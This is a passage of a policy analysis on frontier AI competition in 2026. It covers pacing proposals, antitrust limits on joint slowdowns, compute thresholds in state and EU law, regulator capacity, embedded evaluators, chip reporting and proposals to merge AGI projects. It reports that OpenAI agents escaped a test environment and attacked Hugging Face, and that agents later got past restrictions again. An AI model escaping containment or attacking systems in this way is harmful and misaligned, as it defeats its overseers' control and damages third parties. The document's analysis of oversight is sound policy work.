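The 2026 accord has a similar weakness. Companies must work with an outside auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. A firm could pick a lenient auditor and still comply. The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but they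 set no limit on how fast any company may develop AI.

Some developers have also made agreements with the US government rather than with each other. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The government can then compare the companies' models before release, which none of the companies can do.

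### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

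This is more direct evidence than any game or experiment that rivals affect decisions about safety, since a leading developer included its competitors in its conditions for a pause. It also fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. But it is better evidence that the closeness of rivals matters than that their number does, because one rival close behind is enough to cancel the pause, while ten that are far behind wouldn't cancel it.

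If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause, because only one firm can have a significant lead over the others. OpenAI and Anthropic are now roughly level on public tests, so the rule would not require either to pause. To pause, they would have to reach an agreement or accept more risk of losing the race than the rule requires.

### Pacing, from July to September 2026

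More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. The online copy has 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

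In the same month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training. By mid-August the race appeared to have slowed, according to Siegler (2026) in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, although the developers had no formal agreement to slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea.

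Dario Amodei then made the most detailed proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which came out on 12 September, he argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6–12 months. By pacing he meant giving companies time to make their models safe, without halting training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
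2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is the only one a developer can take without anyone else's consent, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. It makes sense to start there because hidden progress would undermine any later agreement on pace.

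Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Hassabis supported the proposal too. But three days later, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and had pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety concerns.

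Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Their quick replies made agreement look closer than it was. Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about Amodei's first concern, because companies could still use their unreleased models to build better ones.

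Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Seventeen days after the essay, the White House Accord included outside evaluation, which is close to Amodei's first step, but left out the second.

### October to early December

In October the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, but they didn't get one.

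Zvi reported that in November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time as a way to measure progress, and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower figure is better. If every developer reported it on the same texts, each could see whether a rival's unreleased models were improving faster than agreed. But the figure describes a model after pretraining, so a firm could report steady perplexity while reinforcement learning made its finished models much better.

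On 30 November, several AI leaders made statements within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he also wants the government to be able to block training or releases, and that he suggested a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

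The effect of such a wait depends on how fast development already is. If a company needs six months to get from one model to the next, adding two to three months would cut its pace by 25–33%. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would cut the pace by 67–75%. The rule would therefore limit runaway self-improvement much more than ordinary development, unless companies could do the same work with an older model during the wait.

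On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different approach, with shared limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become and a requirement that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, which hadn't signed the September accord, said there was no way forward without regulation. The leaders agree that somebody should impose limits, but not on what those limits should be. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement.

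Competitors can still act together quickly when nobody loses by it. In early December, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, issued a joint statement urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. Stronger encryption protects all of them, and none had to fall behind in the AGI race to support it.

### What firms did alone

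The actual delays in 2026 came from companies acting alone. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and some work on its Astra model. In late September, after its agents got past restrictions in more incidents, it announced another pause covering its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Its competitors didn't promise to stop in return.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted stronger safeguards first. This was its largest delay, and no incident prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

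OpenAI was level with Anthropic on public tests during this six-week pause, so Anthropic was more cautious than its February policy required. Open-weight models trail the leaders by about four months, so the main commercial risk was that OpenAI would pull ahead. The case suggests that close competition doesn't rule out a short pause. Companies may be more willing to pause than to promise a pause in advance, when they don't know how close their rivals will be.

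OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is the closest the two companies have come to a deal. Both made their promises publicly and separately, and have since let evaluators in. However, according to Zvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither has given them the full access an employee has. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and full access turned out to be expensive and annoying. If evaluators see only part of a company's work, its rivals can't rely on them to detect a secret training run.

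### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

A company can slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law, but agreeing with its competitors to slow down might break it. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, whether such an agreement was legal would depend largely on which of two tests a court applied.

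Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", including price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. Firms can't defend these agreements by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight think a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, in which case a safety argument probably wouldn't be a successful defense. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each decided its own timetable.

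Developers who say that racing makes AI unsafe would be making an argument very similar to one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had stopped its members from competing on price, and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

Having fewer firms wouldn't solve this legal problem. A bare agreement to restrict output is as illegal between two companies as among ten, and an agreement between the two leaders might worry a court more if customers had no good alternative. Caution about the law also makes companies less willing to talk to each other, although communication helped groups cooperate in laboratory experiments.

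### The accusation that pacing is a cartel

Critics liken the plan to a cartel because rivals would agree to supply less than they would under competition. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI's parent and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers consider the leaders' public replies part of an illegal deal that would make paid subscriptions worth less. They don't object to companies slowing down individually. The court would first have to find that a few posts and an essay amounted to an agreement.

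The companies would also have a financial reason to agree, even if they didn't care about safety. Each spends heavily to avoid falling behind the other. If OpenAI's fixed cost is at least $25 billion a year, as its compute budget suggests, a six-month halt could save it up to $12.5 billion while its customers kept paying. Long contracts for computing would reduce the saving. Because the companies could profit from a halt, a regulator can't take their motives on trust, but the same agreement could also be good for safety.

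Dave Karpf asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposed law regulatory capture, because large labs can absorb the fixed cost of complying and small firms can't. Whether he is right depends on who has to comply. An extra $100 million a year would barely affect a company that spends $10 billion, but it would use up the budget of many startups. A law that covered only the largest training runs would avoid most of the problem, although it would miss dangerous smaller models.

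### Exemptions and government roles

Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that the second step would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. So far, American officials have mostly said that safety work doesn't need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The FTC has also opened an investigation into several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited frontier labs to discuss their concerns.

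The Justice Department has reportedly considered new guidance, and Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement as a model. In it, the two antitrust agencies assured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. Similar guidance would help developers warn each other about a dangerous flaw. But according to Mondaq, the 2014 approach doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which Amodei's second step requires.

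Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) leaned the same way as the officials. They opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance, such as a letter from the Justice Department stating whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another said that major developers had already shown they don't have the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance.

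Regulation would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law don't have to make agreements with each other. It would also bind firms that would never sign a pact. Amodei makes this argument for legislation, but he told companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that lawmakers in California and in Congress put forward proposals in November.

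### Chinese developers and neolabs

Some Chinese developers have joined international agreements. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made safety commitments of their own through a Chinese industry alliance. But no Chinese developer took part in the White House agreements, and none has joined the American companies in calling for a slower pace.

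The pacing proposal gave Chinese firms little reason to agree. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while still restricting its access to advanced chips, and without letting a slowdown help China overtake the United States. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Chinese firms could reasonably see a deal on these terms as a promise to stay behind.

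The US and Chinese governments have made a little more progress than the companies. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Reuters reported that the United States calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement referred to an AI dialogue. A channel for reporting incidents can stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't limit either country's developers.

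Neolabs have had an even smaller role. The chief scientist of Thinking Machines signed the employees' letter, but neither his company nor any other neolab signed the September accord. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about a voluntary framework for government review of new models, which came out of a White House meeting in August and which Washington kept private. The neolabs' absence matters most for standards meant to last until 2030, since a neolab that catches up by then will have had no part in writing them.

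### Forecasts of cooperation

In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.5% chance that three or more frontier labs would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. The question resolved no. The four leaders' statements of September 2026 might not have counted even if they had come in time, because the leaders supported the same idea separately rather than committing to it jointly.

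The same forecasters gave a 0.1% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause of all training runs above a certain size before 2026. Nine months after that deadline, OpenAI announced something fairly close to such a pause. The forecast held for 2025, but the episode shows how quickly a serious incident can change what a company will do.

In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate* gave an 11% chance that every frontier lab would be working with at least one other on safety or alignment research at the start of 2030, up from 7% in November. One lab working alone would make the answer no, so the probability depends heavily on the number of labs. If each lab independently had a 70% chance of having a partner, the chance that all of them did would be 34% with three labs and 12% with six. Forecasters could therefore expect a lot of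 collaboration and still give a low probability.

Forecasters also gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030, and a 75% chance that a developer would release a frontier model in 2029 without third-party evaluation. Both forecasts predate the Hugging Face attack, the September accord and the US–China dialogue. The accord should lower the second figure somewhat, since the five developers with the largest known training runs have now promised to use outside auditors, but it covers only the companies that signed.

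## How a larger field changes the work of oversight

A law can bind developers that would never sign a voluntary accord, but somebody has to check whether they obey it. Some of this work grows with the number of firms and some with the number of models, so even six companies could overwhelm a regulator if each released a new model every month.

### Which tasks grow with models and which with firms

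California's SB 53 applies some duties to the firm as a whole and others to each model release. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months. One framework can cover all of a firm's models, but the firm must issue a separate transparency report each time it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one.

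| Task | Grows mainly with |
|---|---|
| Finding developers above the threshold | firms, including those just below it |
| Reviewing safety policies and security | firms |
| Yearly audits | firms |
| Testing before release | models and major updates |
| Reading transparency reports | models and major updates |
| Responding to incidents | how many systems are in use, and how widely |
| Designing tests | neither, to any great extent |

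Finding the developers is difficult because many don't disclose their training compute. Illinois requires them to register, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but officials still have to look for firms that don't.

Incidents are the least predictable part of the work. Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One serious incident can occupy most of a small team, and a larger field makes it more likely that two happen at once.

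### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluation body has 50 staff who each work 46 weeks a year. Ten of them design tests, which leaves 1,840 person-weeks a year for other work. Reviewing one firm's policies, security and incident reports takes 40 person-weeks a year, and fully evaluating one model takes 100. Each firm releases two near-frontier models a year, at random times, and the body has 30 days to test each model.

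| Near-frontier models a year | Firms | Person-weeks left per model | Models it can test fully | Share of the year with two or more models in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 344 | all 5 | 6% |
| 15 | 8 | 101 | all 15 | 35% |
| 50 | 25 | 17 | 8 | 92% |

With 15 models, the body has just enough staff over the whole year, but it can't keep up when evaluations overlap. Finishing a full evaluation in 30 days takes about 23 people, so a team of 40 can't fully test two models at once, which it would need to do for about a third of the year. Real releases probably overlap more than this, because developers often time them to respond to a rival's.

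With 50 models, the body can test eight properly or give every model about a sixth of the time it needs. Testing all 50 properly would take about 140 staff. Testing every model briefly is also risky, because a low-budget test can make a model look less capable than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

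### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 1e26 FLOP and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The last column below is a judgement based on the earlier estimates of training compute.

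| Law | Trigger | Dates | Developers it probably catches today |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 FLOP | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 12 or more |
| California SB 53 | 1e26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | in force since January 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI |
| New York RAISE Act | same as California | in force from January 2027 | the same five |
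| Illinois SB 315 | same as California | enacted in 2026, audits from January 2028 | the same five |

Some Chinese companies may also have passed 1e26 FLOP. The EU unit that oversees the most advanced models will cover Moonshot AI and DeepSeek as well as the American leaders, according to the Croatian news site tportal (*Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*).

The three state laws differ more in what they require than in whom they cover. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent third-party audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's attorney general and emergency management agency enforce the law together, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. New York gave rule-making powers to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes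 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York also cut its maximum fines by 90% before the law took effect, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Low fines are a bigger problem in a large field, because a regulator that can check only one model in six needs fines six times as large to deter violations as well as one that checks every model.

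### What happens to each threshold as the field grows

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers every year. Epoch's median projection is 235 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030, when a training run of that size might cost about $20 million. A run at the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP would cost about $2 million. Unless lawmakers raise these thresholds, regulators will spend much of their time on firms with a tiny fraction of the leaders' compute. California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it.

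A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a fairly steady number of firms, perhaps three to eight in 2030. However, it could release a developer from regulation just because a rival trained a bigger model. Firms couldn't be sure in advance whether the law would apply to them, because that would depend on rivals' plans. Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run, which the company that trained it may keep secret.

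The EU has the easiest way to move towards such a rule. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission can itself amend the compute threshold, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out. California's law requires only an annual review of its definitions. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes, considering how easily developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and how easily outsiders can check.

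Adding a revenue test excludes small companies, but it also excludes a well-funded neolab with nothing to sell. Suppose Safe Superintelligence trained a model with 1e27 FLOP and kept it in-house. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have to report critical incidents but would not have to produce a safety framework or summaries of the risks from internal use. It would not have to publish a transparency report either, because that duty begins only when a developer makes a model available to others.

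New York's original test would have closed this gap. It covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Lawmakers replaced it with the revenue test to match California. The change simplified compliance for today's large companies but could exempt the kind of company that might join the race by 2030.

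A company would find it harder to avoid the revenue test by splitting up, because California also counts the revenue of affiliates. A small laboratory with a large parent company would therefore qualify as large.

### Regulating firms instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample rule applies to any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They expected the US frontier to consist of five to ten firms. A rule like this could cover a neolab with no revenue if it spent enough.

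They argue, in part, that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used less than 1e26 FLOP. It did well partly because it used more compute to answer each question, which a training-compute threshold doesn't count.

Training compute is also hard to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count failed runs, experiments that didn't help, and the computing that produced synthetic data. If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold, lawmakers have to decide whether the law covers the new model. States could set different rules, and companies could plan their training to stay just below the threshold. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid these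 problems, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities.

Some risks don't come from any one model. A developer could let a spy steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model, even if none is above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a change in how the company operates can quickly make a safe product risky. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after shipping it, so regulating drugs one at a time makes more sense.

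Regulating the firm also means regulators don't have to decide what counts as a new model. Each company could report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and file an extra report whenever it took an unusually risky step. Eight firms reporting quarterly would send a regulator 32 routine reports a year, however many models they released. That is a big advantage when one company can release 19 notable models in a year, as OpenAI did in 2025.

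Defenders of compute thresholds reply that nobody has a better early indicator. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and that it is fairly easy to measure and verify. Research spending has accounting problems too, since a company could divide it among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators would notice, because there are so few possible offenders and the law can already treat related companies as one.

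A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities might spread to firms well behind the frontier. If a model that cost $50 million could help someone build a biological weapon, a rule for companies that spend $1 billion would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer, though they think the leading firms would still need rules of their own. SB 53 leaves the same gap, and according to its text, additional legislation may be needed if smaller developers' models become dangerous.

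Lawmakers have combined the two approaches. SB 53 uses the size of a model to decide which firms to regulate, then imposes many of its duties on the whole firm. This seems a reasonable compromise while the leading firms are also the main source of danger, but regulators still need someone to test the models.

### How much capacity regulators have

The EU has the strongest powers of the bodies that do this work. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies that don't comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

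The office has far too few staff for its powers. Of its 145 staff, 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article in the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS, overseeing the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people, and the EU's pay scales slow hiring. The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

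The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked leading developers about safety and security, and wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Officials can write to 30 companies almost as easily as to three, but they then have to read and check 30 replies. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

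The AI Office also launched complaint and whistleblower tools (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These should scale better than inspections because much of the information comes from people who already know about a problem. A larger field would still produce more complaints to investigate.

Britain has more people to test models but no legal power to demand access. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that the institute evaluated over 30 models in its first two years, which is about 15 a year. If the whole annual budget went on testing, it would provide £4.4 million per model at that rate, or £1.3 million at 50 models a year. The true figures are lower because the institute also does research.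 In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

More money doesn't guarantee the institute access to models, because it relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. By October, the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But Anthropic had said that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The delay in these cases was unrelated to the number of models or testers.

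The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Anthropic spends $10 million on computing and infrastructure in a little over two hours. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

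American testing is also voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to any model that meets the test's threshold, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews are keeping up with the number of new models.

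Private evaluators such as METR add some capacity, but they have no legal power to demand access either. The auditing industry is also new. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 postponed mandatory audits until 2030 to give auditors time to meet the demand. The final law doesn't require audits. Illinois expects auditors to be ready by 2028. They should be able to handle five large developers by then, but governments, auditors and developers will all compete for the same specialists.

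### Evaluators inside each company

Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company would make the work of oversight depend more on the number of firms. A resident team has to learn a company's systems only once, so it can assess the fifth model of the year with much less work than the first. It can also follow models that the company never releases, which pre-release tests would miss.

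A useful oversight team needs computing power for its own tests, access to unreleased models and internal records, and people who understand both training and security. It also needs the right to report its findings outside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have given evaluators some access, but not the full access an employee has. Even complete access might not be enough without a regulator to back the team. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threat of investigation and punishment keeps supervisors from becoming "well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure".

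With ten evaluators at each firm, three firms would need 30, eight would need 80, and 25 would need 250. Eight firms look manageable, but 25 would need more evaluators than the EU AI Office has staff. The teams would also be more intrusive at small firms. Ten evaluators would barely be noticeable among Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but Safe Superintelligence would have one for every five staff. A team of one or two would be less intrusive but couldn't cover all the work.

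Evaluators who spend years at one company may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. Moving them between companies would reduce this risk and let them compare how carefully each company works. But companies might then worry about their secrets reaching rivals, especially if the evaluators had worked at many of them.

Another proposal is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law under a government agency's supervision. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI that would bind every frontier developer. If member fees funded it, its budget could grow with the field. But lawmakers would still have to decide who counts as a frontier developer, and a revenue test could exclude the same neolabs as the state laws.

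### Watching the chips

Regulators could also ask the companies that make and rent out chips to report on their customers. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can track the computing resources pretraining requires to see which developers are scaling it up. There are far fewer large suppliers than developers. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so reports from those five would cover most of it. A new neolab that rented chips from one of them would appear in that company's report, so the regulator wouldn't have to find the neolab first.

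The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large computing clusters and models trained with more than 1e26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The cluster threshold was a theoretical capacity of 1e20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. Running at 40% of that capacity, such a cluster could perform 1e26 operations in 29 days. But a developer with about 8,000 of these chips could do the same in a year while staying far below the cluster threshold.

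Reports of total computing use would reveal a developer that trains slowly on fewer chips. Training a model with 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, however many chips share the work, so a cloud company could report any customer that used that much in a year. A customer could still divide the work equally among four suppliers, each of which would see only 17.5 million hours. The regulator would therefore need a lower reporting threshold and a way to combine the reports.

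Google, Meta and xAI train on their own chips, so they would be reporting on themselves. Even an independent supplier may not know what its customers are doing. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of attempts at problems, which can look to the supplier much like answering users' questions. The supplier could ask for more information, but customers have good reasons to keep their work confidential.

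New reporting duties would also do little about chips that companies have already bought. A year-long run of 1e26 FLOP needs only about 0.05% of the AI compute the world had at the end of 2025. Records of past sales would help trace those chips, but the buyers may have since resold them.

Other countries can hide even more. The chips smuggled into China through 2025 would be enough for about 80 of these year-long runs at once. American rules could require Nvidia to report its sales, but they couldn't make the operator of a Chinese data centre report how it used the chips. China also makes its own chips.

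Open-weight models are even harder to oversee this way. A firm that downloads one can adapt it with a small fraction of the computing power its developer used, and would probably never appear in a supplier's report. As Caputo argues, a shift away from pretraining also makes the amount of computing power a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

These problems are most serious for developers well behind the leaders. In Epoch's median projection, a near-frontier firm in 2030 needs a cluster worth about $20 billion. A project that size would be very hard to hide from suppliers or power companies, at least in countries whose governments wanted to find it.

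## Whether to reduce the number of projects

Regulators would have less to check if fewer organisations trained frontier models. Some writers want governments to reduce the number by merging the leading projects or controlling who can start a new one. A "project" here means one organised effort to build AGI. Several firms can share a project, so the number of projects can fall without any firm closing.

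### National and joint projects

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. When some readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he would never call for a bailout and wanted the government to seize them. That would be hard to do cheaply, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and investors valued Anthropic alone at about $1.5 trillion in late October.

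State ownership wouldn't by itself reduce the number of projects, because a government could own five laboratories and let them compete. To reduce the number, the government would have to merge their research or close all but the leading laboratory. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control of any kind. He points out that every major technological revolution has led to calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. This is weak evidence against government control of AI, since AI may be more dangerous than the earlier technologies.

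A milder plan would centralise only part of the work. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give an example in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought. One body would do all the pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would fine-tune them and sell access. The companies could own this body jointly, or a government could own it.

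Customers would still have a choice of products, and nobody would race to pretrain the largest model. But reinforcement learning now takes most of the training compute. If companies ran that stage themselves, they could race there instead, so the joint body would probably have to control the largest reinforcement learning runs as well.

### An international project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill tentatively argues that the most desirable feasible plan is for a group of mostly democratic governments to own the project. His model is Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites.

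Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how countries jointly ran Intelsat, a satellite communications system. The United States could have built it alone, but worked with other countries to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision required up to another 12.5%, so it always needed some support from its allies on those. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

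Intelsat covered every continent by 1969 and had a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. The United States held more than 40% of the votes at first because the founders had agreed to renegotiate later, and a new agreement capped its share at 40% from 1973. Regional satellite systems and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and it became a private company in 2001.

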